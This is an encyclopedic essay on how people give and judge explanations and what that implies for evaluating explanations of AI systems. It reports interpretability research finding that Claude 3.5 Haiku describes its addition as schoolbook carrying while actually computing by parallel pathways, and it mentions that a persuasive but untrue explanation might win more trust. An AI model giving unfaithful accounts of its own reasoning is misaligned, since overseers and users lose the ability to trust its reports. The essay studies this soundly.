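# The psychology of explanation: why people's explanations vary and are often shallow, and what that means for judging explanations of AI

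## What counts as an explanation, of the world or of an AI system

An explanation is an attempt to increase someone's understanding of why or how something happens. The psychology of explanation is the study of how people make and judge explanations, which ones they ask for and find satisfying, and how much they know about the things they explain. For most of the twentieth century, philosophers of science did most of the work on explanation, while psychologists mostly touched on it when studying problem-solving or expertise. The subject now matters to computer scientists too, because they build and test explanations of AI systems whose workings even the developers mostly do not understand.

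### Prediction, understanding, explanation and theory

Nearly every driver can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but far fewer can say in any detail why it does. *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* (Wilson and Keil, 1998), by a philosopher and a psychologist, uses this case to help rank four abilities from weakest to strongest: prediction, understanding, explanation and theory.

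A person can predict something by knowing only a regularity, such as that a red sky at night means good weather tomorrow. Understanding adds some sense of how and why the thing happens, though this sense may stay unspoken. World-class athletes who become coaches, for example, often understand a move perfectly but cannot explain it to a novice. Explanation makes the understanding explicit, for another person or for oneself, as when a parent tells a teenager that turning a car's key sends energy from the battery to a starting motor, which then turns over the engine. A theory is broader and more systematic. It ties together a wide range of phenomena, including things nobody can observe directly, so a person who has one can keep explaining when the teenager asks why current makes a motor turn.

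People who can explain something can usually also make predictions about it. Someone who can explain in detail why a car starts can also predict what will happen if a particular part breaks or the temperature drops sharply, and may have useful things to say about a lawnmower. But people can predict things without being able to explain them, which is why Wilson and Keil rank explanation above prediction. They stress one exception, which is that people often explain well what they could never have predicted. In their example, a touchy Uncle Jack at a wedding may take an offhand remark as a compliment or an insult. Nobody can know beforehand which it will be, but afterwards relatives who know him can easily understand either reaction. Wilson and Keil compare such explanations to a pair of glasses, which help the wearer see what is going on without revealing the future. A test that scored explanations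 only by the predictions they support would miss much of the value of explanations like these.

Their definition of explanation is deliberately loose: "an apparently successful attempt to increase the understanding" of something. An attempt can fail. Doctors in past centuries gave rich accounts of disease that were wrong in key respects, and those accounts were still explanations. Explanation also always has a psychological side, because it aims at understanding, which happens in somebody's head. The word "apparently" raises a difficulty, because people accept a statement as an explanation when it seems to them, at least for a while, to increase understanding, whether or not it does.

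In ordinary usage, too, people seem to reserve the word "explanation" for an account that somebody has actually understood. *Explanation*, Lombrozo's review of research by philosophers and psychologists, describes a 2014 experiment by Waskan and colleagues in which participants read a popular science article about a "Dr. Brown" and his complex model of gamma-ray bursts. In one version, Brown had found patterns that let any competent astrophysicist see why the bursts occur. In another, somebody would find such patterns in time, and in a third, the model was too complex for anyone ever to use in that way. The researchers later asked whether the article had contained a sentence stating that Brown's work provided an explanation, which no version had. Over 80% of those who read the first version misremembered seeing the sentence, compared with roughly half of those who read either of the others.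 Practising scientists showed the same pattern with fewer errors. Lombrozo cautions that readers of the first version also learned that simple high-level patterns exist, and that alone may have produced the false memories.

### Explanation without a listener

The philosopher Carl Hempel wanted a concept of scientific explanation that excluded all of this psychology. His *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965) defends the covering-law model at length. On this model, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the requirements for the main version, which is deductive: the premises must be true, the description of the event must follow from them logically, and at least one premise must be a law that the derivation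 needs. For example, all gases expand when they heat up at constant pressure, and this sample heated up at constant pressure, so it expanded. A second version covers statistical laws, which make the event highly probable instead of certain. For the car, the premises would have to include laws of electricity, mechanics and combustion, along with the state of the battery and the engine, but nothing about the teenager.

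Hempel compared explanation to mathematical proof, which is sound or unsound whether or not a beginner can follow it. He acknowledged that explaining something to a person is different. He recalled a newspaper story about a man whose house went cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. The man only needed someone to point this out, whatever he knew about the physical laws involved.

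A derivation can meet the model's requirements without being an explanation. Anyone can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this derivation explains the shadow's length. The same laws also let us derive the pole's height from the length of its shadow. That derivation is equally valid, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. One common diagnosis is that an explanation has to cite causes, which a valid derivation doesn't have to do.

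Two of Hempel's ideas are still useful. One is that an account can be right or wrong about its subject however it strikes the listener. The other is that an explanation which also explained every fact and law it relied on would never end. Every explanation therefore stops somewhere, and stopping is not a fault in itself. But everyday explanations stop strikingly soon. Most car owners run out of answers after one or two further "why" or "how" questions, and Wilson and Keil report that people often do not notice this until they try to answer.

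### Four things that people call explanations of an AI system

Researchers use the word "explanation" for several different things when the subject is an AI system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines highlighted inputs, written reasons and reasoning traces as kinds of explanation. Researchers who study the insides of models offer descriptions of internal parts.

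| Kind of explanation | What it consists of | Example for the answer "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs, or feature attribution | Scores for the parts of the input that influenced the output | "Dallas" and "capital" score high; "the" scores close to zero |
| Written reasons | A justification of the answer in ordinary prose | "Austin, because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas." |
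| Reasoning trace | The text that the model writes while working towards its answer | "Dallas is a city in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." |
| Researchers' description of internal parts | An account of what is active inside the model and what it does | Activity that represents Texas comes first and leads on to "Austin" |

One common way to produce highlights is to delete or mask one word at a time and record how much the output changes. Written reasons and reasoning traces can look identical, but they may relate to the answer differently. A reason written after the answer cannot have influenced it. A trace comes before the answer and is available to the model when it produces the answer, so it can influence the answer, though it may not have done so in a given case. Researchers introduced reasoning traces chiefly to get better answers to hard problems, as Sun notes, and a trace becomes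 an explanation only when somebody reads it as one.

The Texas example comes from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers report finding activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas. When they replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" activity, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is good evidence because the test did not depend on how sensible the description sounded.

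Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a newer method that turns a model's internal activity directly into English sentences. One copy of the model describes the activity, and a second copy tries to rebuild the original activity from that description. A closer match earns a better score. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be wrong. More fundamentally, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good match shows the text carries enough information to identify the internal state, but leaves open whether the text correctly describes what the state does.

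### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

The usual terms for judging such explanations are plausibility and faithfulness, as defined in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the decision.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation of how it adds 36 and 59. It can do the sum without writing out any steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that it uses pathways working in parallel. One computes the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. The researchers think the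 likely reason is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic by itself. Judging the explanation unfaithful depends on the researchers' own account of the model's internal computation, and they acknowledge that their method captures only a fraction of that computation, even for short inputs.

Simulatability is how well a person given an explanation can predict what the system will do on new inputs. To measure it, an experimenter shows someone the explanation for one case, changes the input, and asks them to predict the new answer. Some researchers also treat successful prediction as a sign of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaces the person with a second model and measures how much the first model's explanation improves the second one's predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users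 Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness.

As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, inferring faithfulness from good predictions requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Addition gives us reason to doubt this. Someone who believed that the model carries the 1, as a schoolchild does, would predict that it answers 85 when asked for 47 plus 38, and would very probably be right. But the model reaches the total by a different method, and correct predictions on sums that both methods get right can't show which one it uses. An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict. A complete printout of the model's internal calculations would be perfectly faithful, but no human reader could predict anything from it. Judging by the gamma-ray experiment, most people would hesitate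 to call it an explanation.

A false explanation can still help its users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with highlighted words more and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. In a more realistic example, a judge consults a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the program's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

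People also cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's process by inspecting the explanation. Anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need it explained. An explanation always loses something because it simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use than require a perfect match.

The usual measures of explanations still rely heavily on human judgment. Researchers commonly score highlighted inputs by how well they match the words that human annotators marked as relevant, and Sun treats this agreement as a proxy for plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using any such annotations to test faithfulness, because they reflect what people think the model should do. A faithful explanation of a mistaken answer should reveal the mistake, and would match the annotations poorly.

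The psychology of explanation raises another worry about the key. If the people who wrote it explain things in many different ways, and can't answer more than a question or two about their explanations, then agreement with them may be a poor guide even to how people reach their own judgements. On the other hand, the parent's few words about the battery and the motor were shallow but still told the teenager something true and useful, so an account of the whole internal process may be more than anyone needs. If human explanations are varied and shallow, should people judge an explanation of an AI system against the explanation a person would have given, the reader's sense of having understood, the predictions it makes possible, or the process inside the machine?

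## Experiments on which explanations people give and prefer

People's explanations vary partly because most "why" questions have several correct answers. Aristotle sorted the answers into four kinds. Philosophers still call these his four causes, although most people now use "cause" to mean only one of them, the efficient cause. *The structure and function of explanations* (Lombrozo, 2006) treats them as modes of explanation, each picking out a different aspect of an answer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, uses all four to answer "Why does this pen contain ink?"

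- **Efficient:** somebody filled it with ink.
- **Final:** pens are for writing, and writing takes ink.
- **Formal:** it is a pen, and pens contain ink.
- **Material:** the pen's material stops the ink from leaking out.

Psychologists now usually call efficient explanations mechanistic and final explanations functional. All four answers are true at once, so two people who explain the pen differently may both be right. This is a problem for anyone who wants to grade explanations against a single human answer.

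Whether people accept a kind of explanation depends on the topic. In experiments by Prasada and Dillingham, which Lombrozo describes, people found it natural to say that a carrot is crunchy because it is a carrot, but odd to say that a car has a radio because it is a car. Frequency can't account for the difference, because people judged crunchiness to be as common among carrots as radios are among cars. They seem to regard crunchiness as part of what it is to be a carrot.

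The explanations people prefer also depend on their task. In an experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues that Miller describes, some participants had to work out what caused organisms to have certain traits, others had to sort the organisms into groups, and others had to say what the traits were for. Each group gave higher ratings to the kind of explanation that suited its task.

### Miller's four findings

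Miller surveyed more than 250 publications because he thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He drew four main findings: explanations are contrastive, are selected from many causes, cite causes more than probabilities, and are social. The evidence is better for some of these findings than for others.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Lombrozo (2012), in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said that he robbed banks because that's where the money is. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. Similarly, if a program sorts pictures of small animals, "it has six legs" is a good reason for labelling one a beetle rather than a spider, but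 not for labelling it a beetle rather than a fly, which also has six legs.

Chin-Parker and Cantelon tested the idea that people use contrasts when they explain. They asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. The first group mentioned more features overall, while the second concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories. This is reasonable evidence for the idea, but weaker evidence for Miller's further claim that every why-question contains a contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers Miller cites, reject that claim. They think a merely curious person may want the whole causal story, with no alternative in mind.

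Even with a contrast in place, an event usually has far too many causes to mention, so people select one or two. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a short story in which Mr Jones dies when a truck, driven by a teenager on drugs, hits his car. Another psychologist later mapped the story and found more than 20 events and 30 causes. Participants imagined being in Mr Jones's family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to wish he had taken his usual route home if the story had him take an unusual one, or that he had left work at his usual time if it had him leave early. Participants who instead took the side of the teenager's family more often changed something the teenager had done.

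Many experiments of this sort support selection, but wishing an event away differs somewhat from offering it as an explanation. Hilton and colleagues asked about explanations directly, by having participants read about an accident on an icy road and rate possible explanations for it. The road was equally icy in every case, but participants gave the highest ratings when somebody had sprayed it with water on purpose, lower ratings when somebody had spilled the water by accident, and the lowest when the water came from a storm.

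Miller's finding about probabilities concerns what a good explanation mentions. He gives the invented example of a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students scored around 50% won't satisfy her, because she wants to know what produced her mark. In experiments that Lombrozo reports, people asked to find the cause of an event overwhelmingly requested information about possible mechanisms and showed much less interest in what tends to accompany such events. People still use probabilities when they choose between explanations, as the experiments on simplicity below show.

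People fit explanations to what they think the listener already knows. "Faulty seals" seems a better explanation of the Challenger space shuttle's explosion in 1986 than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", because everybody already knows about the oxygen. This is so even though the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals, in this example, are only a likely one. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, add that explaining something a person already understands can wrongly suggest that they might not understand it.

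Lombrozo cites studies that provide some direct evidence of this give and take. Young children repeated a question after getting an answer that explained nothing, and adult learners asked for more when experts had underestimated what they knew. But most experiments on explanation are badly suited to testing the social finding, because the participant reads a fixed text alone and can't ask questions.

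### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, ran four experiments on how people choose between an explanation with one cause and an explanation with several. The experiments used invented diseases on an alien planet, which kept participants from relying on what they knew about medicine. For example, an alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Participants had to choose the most satisfying explanation for Treda's symptoms.

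In the first experiment, 96% of the students who knew nothing about how common the diseases were chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. Many said that one disease was more likely than two. They may well have been right, since this is true if all three diseases are about equally rare.

For the second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. This makes it possible to calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. For two competing explanations it looks like this:

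P(one disease | symptoms) / P(two diseases | symptoms) = [P(symptoms | one disease) / P(symptoms | two diseases)] × [P(one disease) / P(two diseases)]

The left-hand side is how many times more likely the one-disease explanation is than the two-disease explanation, given the symptoms. The ratio in the first pair of brackets compares how probable the symptoms are under each explanation. Here they are certain under both, so this ratio is 1 and drops out. The remaining ratio is how common the one disease is compared with the combination of the other two.

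Suppose that each disease affects 50 of the 750 aliens, or 1 in 15. If catching one disease doesn't change the chance of catching another, then 1/15 × 1/15, or 1 in 225, have both Morad's disease and a Humel infection. That is about 3 aliens, compared with 50 who have Tritchet's syndrome. Tritchet's syndrome is 15 times as likely as the combination, so it is correct to prefer the single cause.

Suppose that Tritchet's syndrome still affects 50 aliens, but Morad's disease affects 610 and Humel infections affect 620. The chance of having both Morad's disease and a Humel infection is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 67%, which is roughly 504 aliens. Having those two diseases is now ten times as likely as having Tritchet's syndrome, so anyone who concludes that Treda has Tritchet's syndrome alone is making a mistake. The two explanations are equally likely when Morad's disease and Humel infections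 each affect about a quarter of the population.

The table shows how many students chose the single disease in five of the eight conditions. It also includes Lombrozo's third experiment, in which 108 students watched aliens appear one at a time on a screen and had to work out the frequencies themselves.

| Aliens with both other diseases, for every 50 with Tritchet's | Correct answer | Chose one disease, given numbers | Chose one disease, shown individual aliens |
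|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One disease | 94% | 96% |
| 56 | Two, narrowly | 89% | 59% |
| 73 | Two | 61% | not tested |
| 100 | Two | 67% | 56% |
| 504 | Two | 39% | 41% |

The students clearly took the frequencies into account, but they also leaned towards the single disease. Lombrozo calculates that the group in the second experiment behaved as if one disease were about four times as likely as the frequencies implied, with a margin of error from 2.3 to 6. This calculation treats the percentage of students who chose an explanation as one person's degree of confidence in it, but the same percentages could come from a mixture of people who always pick the simpler answer and people who work out which is more likely. Each condition also had only 18 students, so the individual percentages in that column are rough.

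Poor arithmetic was not the main problem. Most students (69%) solved a separate problem that required the same multiplication, and they were barely more likely than the rest to choose two diseases.

Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted people's memories. In the third experiment, Tritchet's syndrome affected about 7% of the aliens. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the one-disease explanation, students who chose two diseases estimated the syndrome's frequency at 8% on average, and those who chose one disease estimated it at 19%. The students who chose one disease may have misjudged the frequency first and then chosen accordingly. But Lombrozo's 2016 review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, mentions later work that suggests the reverse, because the overestimate was larger when people explained the symptoms before recalling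 the frequencies.

The preference shrank greatly when Lombrozo did the multiplication for the students. In the fourth experiment, she told one group that about 73 aliens had both diseases and 50 had Tritchet's syndrome. Only 17% still chose the single disease, compared with 61% in the same condition of the second experiment. So people seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they are unsure of the probabilities, as they nearly always are outside the laboratory.

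The number of unexplained causes may be a better measure of simplicity than the total number of causes. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation*, imagine one doctor who blames a patient's symptoms on pneumonia and a sarcoma, and another who gives the same diagnosis but adds that an HIV infection contributed to both. The second doctor names more causes but leaves only the HIV infection unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, tested the two measures against each other in similar cases. They found that people favoured explanations with fewer unexplained causes, and found no sign that people cared about the total number.

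### When people prefer more causes, or broader ones

Treda's case was unusually favorable to the simple explanation, because Tritchet's syndrome always produced both symptoms. If it produced them in only one sufferer in twenty, and 50 aliens had each disease, two or three aliens would have both symptoms because of Tritchet's syndrome and about three because of the other two diseases. The complex explanation would then be slightly more likely than the simple one, even though it started out 15 times less likely.

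Simple explanations are usually more likely to begin with, but they often fit the data less well. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, propose that people handle this trade-off with two opposing rules of thumb. People take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely in the first place, and complexity as a sign that it fits what happened. On this account, people can reasonably prefer complexity in one situation and simplicity in another, though either preference can also be mistaken.

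In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults strongly preferred the simpler explanation when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects. They preferred it only modestly when the two causes acted together to produce a single effect, and in a third arrangement they preferred the complex explanation. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*, note that studies in more natural settings have found people more satisfied with complex explanations. They also warn against applying the alien experiments directly to real medical apps, because real patients know something about diseases and many of them read less well than the university students who usually take part.

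People also prefer broad explanations, which account for more of what they have observed. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. Participants much preferred pregnancy to any explanation that covered only one symptom. They also preferred it to the combination of a stomach virus, mononucleosis and giving up exercise. But pregnancy is probably more likely than that combination, so they could have chosen it based on probability alone. Lombrozo describes a better test, in which researchers told participants that a patient definitely had a particular disease. Participants still thought the disease was a better explanation when it accounted for three symptoms than when it accounted for one. Because they already knew the patient had the disease, they must have valued something other than its probability.

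The preference reverses when some of an explanation's predictions are unchecked. For example, a patient might have abnormal levels of alanine, a substance in the blood. Vellereum, an invented disease, always causes abnormal alanine. Pythium, another invented disease, always causes abnormal alanine and abnormal valine, but the valine result is not back yet. If the two diseases are equally common, the patient is equally likely to have either, because both predict the alanine result. Yet people tend to choose Vellereum. One explanation, with some experimental support, is that they assume the valine result will be normal because abnormal results are rare, and then count this guess as evidence against Pythium.

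### Purposes in nature

In a series of experiments, the developmental psychologist Kelemen showed that young children say mountains are for climbing and clouds are for producing rain, just as they say pens are for writing. Adults mostly limit such functional explanations to tools, parts of tools and the traits of living things.

This is sensible, because stating a purpose can be a short way of describing a real cause. Tigers have stripes for camouflage in the sense that their striped ancestors were better hidden, which helped produce the striped tigers alive today. Lombrozo and Carey found that adults accept a functional explanation only when they think the function helped to produce the thing. Climbing doesn't explain why mountains exist, because people's wish to climb them didn't help form them. People can use functional explanations with very little idea of the mechanism, and most people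 who explain a tiger's stripes by camouflage know almost nothing about how natural selection works.

When adults have to answer quickly, they become less selective and tend to accept statements such as "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize". Kelemen and colleagues also tested people with scientific training, who accepted fewer of these statements overall. Lombrozo reports that they too tended to accept them when they had to hurry. Other studies have found the same tendency in adults who never learned the scientific alternative and in people with Alzheimer's disease.

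Kelemen thinks people explain things by purpose by default, and that education suppresses this tendency without replacing it. Lombrozo suggests, more mildly, that people may be applying a useful rule where it doesn't hold. The rule is that a close fit between a thing's structure and some use is often good evidence that the thing exists for that use. A hurried reader might also agree with the statement about the sun because part of it is true, since plants do use sunlight. Physicists' quick agreement suggests that these explanations still appeal to scientists after training and that they need time to resist them, but it doesn't show that physicists believe the sun has a purpose.

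### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked experts and non-experts to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Each explanation came with or without some almost irrelevant neuroscience. People could generally tell good explanations from bad ones, but non-experts got worse at this when the explanations included neuroscience, mostly because it made the bad ones seem better.

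Adding neuroscience to an explanation also makes it longer, so people might have been responding to the length rather than the neuroscience. Later studies that Lombrozo reviews found that people gave higher ratings both to longer explanations of psychological findings and to those that mentioned the brain. Explanations in other sciences also seem better to people when they refer to a more basic science, and people think more highly of a research summary when it includes irrelevant mathematics.

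People have some reason to respond this way. Those who use technical language are often experts, and longer explanations usually contain more information. A reader who can't judge the content has little else to go on. But these cues are unreliable whenever someone can write a long, technical explanation without understanding the subject.

### What a rating measures

The experiments above show that people's tastes in explanations are systematic enough to predict. Ratings only measure how satisfying an explanation is, so the researchers needed other information to tell whether it was also true. Lombrozo could call some choices of Tritchet's syndrome mistakes because she had decided how common each disease was, and Weisberg and colleagues knew which explanations were bad before anyone rated them. People rating explanations of a real event, or of an AI system's answer, usually don't know beforehand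 which ones are correct.

Many people choose a less likely explanation even when asked which is most likely rather than most satisfying. When Lombrozo changed the question in this way, 46% still chose the less likely single disease, which was not reliably fewer than the 61% who had chosen it as the most satisfying. Participants in a study by Leddo and colleagues also misjudged likelihood when explaining why Fred went to a restaurant. They thought it more likely that he was hungry and had money in his pocket than that he was hungry, although the first can't be true unless the second is.

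Usefulness needs a separate test, such as whether people learn more, predict better or make better decisions after reading the explanation. Lombrozo notes that people often feel they understand something when they don't, and that explanations in lessons frequently fail to teach students anything. An explainer may also have a goal other than understanding. Miller points out that if an AI system's explanation is meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might work better than the true one. Users would probably rate it highly, and their ratings would accurately reflect how satisfied they were.

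## Experiments that ask people to explain what they think they understand

In the experiments on preference, people mostly judged explanations written by others. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil instead asked people to rate their own understanding of how things work and then write the explanations themselves. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and many later researchers have used versions of their procedure.

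### The procedure

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, and Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, both describe the procedure, which goes like this:

1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7 by reading examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. One of the examples is about a crossbow.
2. They rate how well they understand how each of 48 things works, such as a zipper or a can opener.
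3. They write a step-by-step account of how four of these things work, in which each step causes the next. Then they rate their understanding of those four again.
4. They answer a question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, and rate themselves again. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, for example, asked how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber.
5. They read a short explanation by an expert and, with that in mind, rate how well they understood the thing before they read it.
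6. They rate how well they understand it now.

The training is meant to teach participants how much a rating of 7 demands. The question and the expert's account help people who are still satisfied with a vague explanation see what it leaves out. For example, someone might write that a zipper's slider pushes the teeth together, and only notice when they read the expert's account that they never said why the teeth stay together.

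The usual measure of the illusion is the difference between the first rating and one of the ratings that follow the explanation. Later researchers calculated from two of the 2002 studies that ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.49), which is a moderate effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 31st percentile.

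Rozenblit and Keil also warned some participants in advance that they would have to explain some of the items on the list. The drop was smaller for these participants but did not disappear. Other researchers have found the illusion in children, and in experts as well as novices.

### Facts, recipes and film plots

People overestimate many of their abilities, so the drop might have reflected ordinary overconfidence. To check, Rozenblit and Keil ran similar studies on knowledge of facts (such as the capitals of countries), procedures (such as cooking pasta) and stories (such as the plots of films). According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, people did not overestimate their knowledge of procedures, and they overestimated their knowledge of facts and stories much less than their knowledge of how devices work.

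This is the main evidence that explanations are a special case, and it has held up only in part. Ethan Meyers's doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports that people showed the illusion for familiar film plots but not for common procedures. In a further experiment, common procedures were on the same list as other things, and the illusion vanished. How far someone's rating falls therefore seems to depend partly on what else they are rating, as well as on what they know about the thing itself.

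### Why people might overrate their understanding

Rozenblit and Keil proposed several causes, each of which should affect explanations more than facts or procedures.

One reason people overestimate how well they understand a device is that they can see many of its parts. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out much of how it moves by following the chain from the pedals to the wheel. They may then assume they could explain this from memory, when they are relying on the bicycle in front of them. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with many visible parts and few hidden ones.

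People may also confuse different levels of explanation. A driver can know that the brake pedal slows the car without knowing how pressing it produces friction at the wheels. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* applies this idea to natural phenomena, where people who understand what they can observe wrongly assume they also understand the underlying mechanism.

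Explanations also lack a clear end point. People can check whether they know the capital of Hungary by trying to name it, but an explanation of how a can opener works could stop at the turning handle, at the wheel that grips the rim, or at the reason steel cuts tin. As Hempel pointed out, every explanation has to stop somewhere, so stopping early doesn't feel like failing. People often retell films and follow recipes but rarely have to explain devices, so they have had few chances to find out how little they can say about how devices work.

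These causes don't easily account for differences between people. Gaviria and Corredor describe research by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Perhaps the graduates remembered once understanding the material, or felt they ought to know it.

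### Knowing what a thing does and knowing how it works

The question "How well do you understand how this works?" is ambiguous. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, give the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants to know which button to press and would be annoyed to hear about short-range radio waves. People in the standard experiment may likewise first rate their functional understanding, which is their knowledge of what a device does and how to use it. After writing a mechanistic explanation, they may instead rate their knowledge of its parts. If so, the two ratings could differ even if both are accurate.

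Several experiments support this idea. Alter and colleagues (2010) asked some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. The illusion was smaller in the second group. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave 83 students the standard procedure with a zipper and an air pump, but told some of them to base their first rating on how well they understood the physical and mechanical workings. This instruction eliminated the illusion for the air pump and reduced it for the zipper.

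Zemla and Corral changed how well people thought they understood devices without asking them to explain anything. They had 329 students rate their understanding of 41 devices. Half saw a picture of each device in one piece, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its hood open. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed parts. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for every device except a spray bottle, for which the picture made almost no difference. In a second experiment without pictures, students who answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than those who answered questions about functions.

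Exposing the parts made people less confident, which is surprising if visible parts make people overconfident. Zemla and Corral point out that devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts and so may be easier to understand, which could explain why Rozenblit and Keil found higher ratings for them. Comparing pictures of the same device avoids this problem, but seeing many unfamiliar parts might lower anyone's confidence, even if they knew what the question meant.

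Confusion about the question can't fully explain the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil also found it for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no function for people to confuse with a mechanism. The illusion seemed somewhat smaller for these than for devices, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They concluded that the confusion was a small factor. Their training examples also showed participants what kind of understanding the scale referred to. The later experiments suggest that confusion may matter more than they thought, at least for devices.

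### Explaining a zipper and doubting snow

Most researchers have assumed that writing an explanation lowers people's ratings of their own understanding because it exposes specific gaps. On this view, someone tries to describe a zipper, finds that they can't say what holds the teeth together, and lowers their rating for zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by asking people to rate how well they understood a list of things, explain one of them, and then rate the whole list again, including the things they had not explained.

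In the first experiment, 240 people recruited online rated six devices, explained one, and rated all six again. The second experiment added a group who copied a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Before each rating, everyone in this experiment was also told to consider whether they could state precisely how each step causes the next. The third experiment replaced four of the devices with two natural phenomena, such as how snow forms, and two economic topics, such as how trade with China affects the average US citizen. The table gives the average ratings before and after.

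| Experiment | The thing they explained | The things they didn't explain | People who only copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | no such group |
| 2 | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| 3 | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

People's ratings of their own understanding fell at least as much for the things they hadn't explained as for the thing they had. Failing to explain a zipper teaches a person nothing about snow, so the drop for snow can't come from discovering a gap in what they know about snow. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people who feel ignorant about one thing start to doubt their understanding of others.

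The people who only copied text also lowered their ratings. In the second experiment, their ratings fell by 0.19 points, about half as much as those of people who had explained something. People often rate themselves higher the first time than the second, even when nothing has happened in between. They may also think harder the second time. Earlier studies of the illusion usually found no drop in their comparison groups, so the drop here may partly reflect how Meyers and colleagues set up the task.

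Subtracting the drop from copying leaves only a small drop for the thing people explained, 0.17 points on a seven-point scale in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third. The 0.17-point drop only just reached statistical significance on a test for a difference in one direction. The remaining drop for the things people didn't explain is larger, at 0.25 and 0.27 points. More people also seem to have dropped out of the groups that had to write an explanation, which could have made those groups more reflective on average. Meyers and colleagues doubt that this produced their results, because the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where dropout differed more between the groups.

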